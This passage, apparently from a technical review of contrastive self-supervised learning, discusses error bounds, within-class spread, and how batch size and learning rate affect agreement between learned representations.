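For two classes with V = 1 and Ṽ = 0.01, the bound is 0.425 with 100 labelled images per class and 0.17 with 1,000. On the trained networks, even a version of the bound with better constants guaranteed only that the error was below 0.45 for two-class tasks with 500 labelled images per class, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

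Awasthi and colleagues also found well-spaced class means and a large spread within classes in their same-class experiment, even though the positives came from the whole class. The spread therefore does not come only from pairing each image with its own copies.

In their follow-up, which compared the representations directly, Luthra and colleagues found that agreement also depended on the learning rate. On Mini-ImageNet, agreement fell as the batch size grew from 256 to 1,024 when the learning rate grew in proportion. When the learning rate stayed constant or grew more slowly, larger batches improved agreement.

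In both papers, the networks were trained on the same images, so the results show the effect of changing the loss, not the effect of having a finite sample. To measure how much the representation depends on the sample, one could train two networks on separate halves of a dataset and compare their cosines on held-out images. Even high agreement would not show that either network is close to the ideal minimiser, because both could have the same bias.
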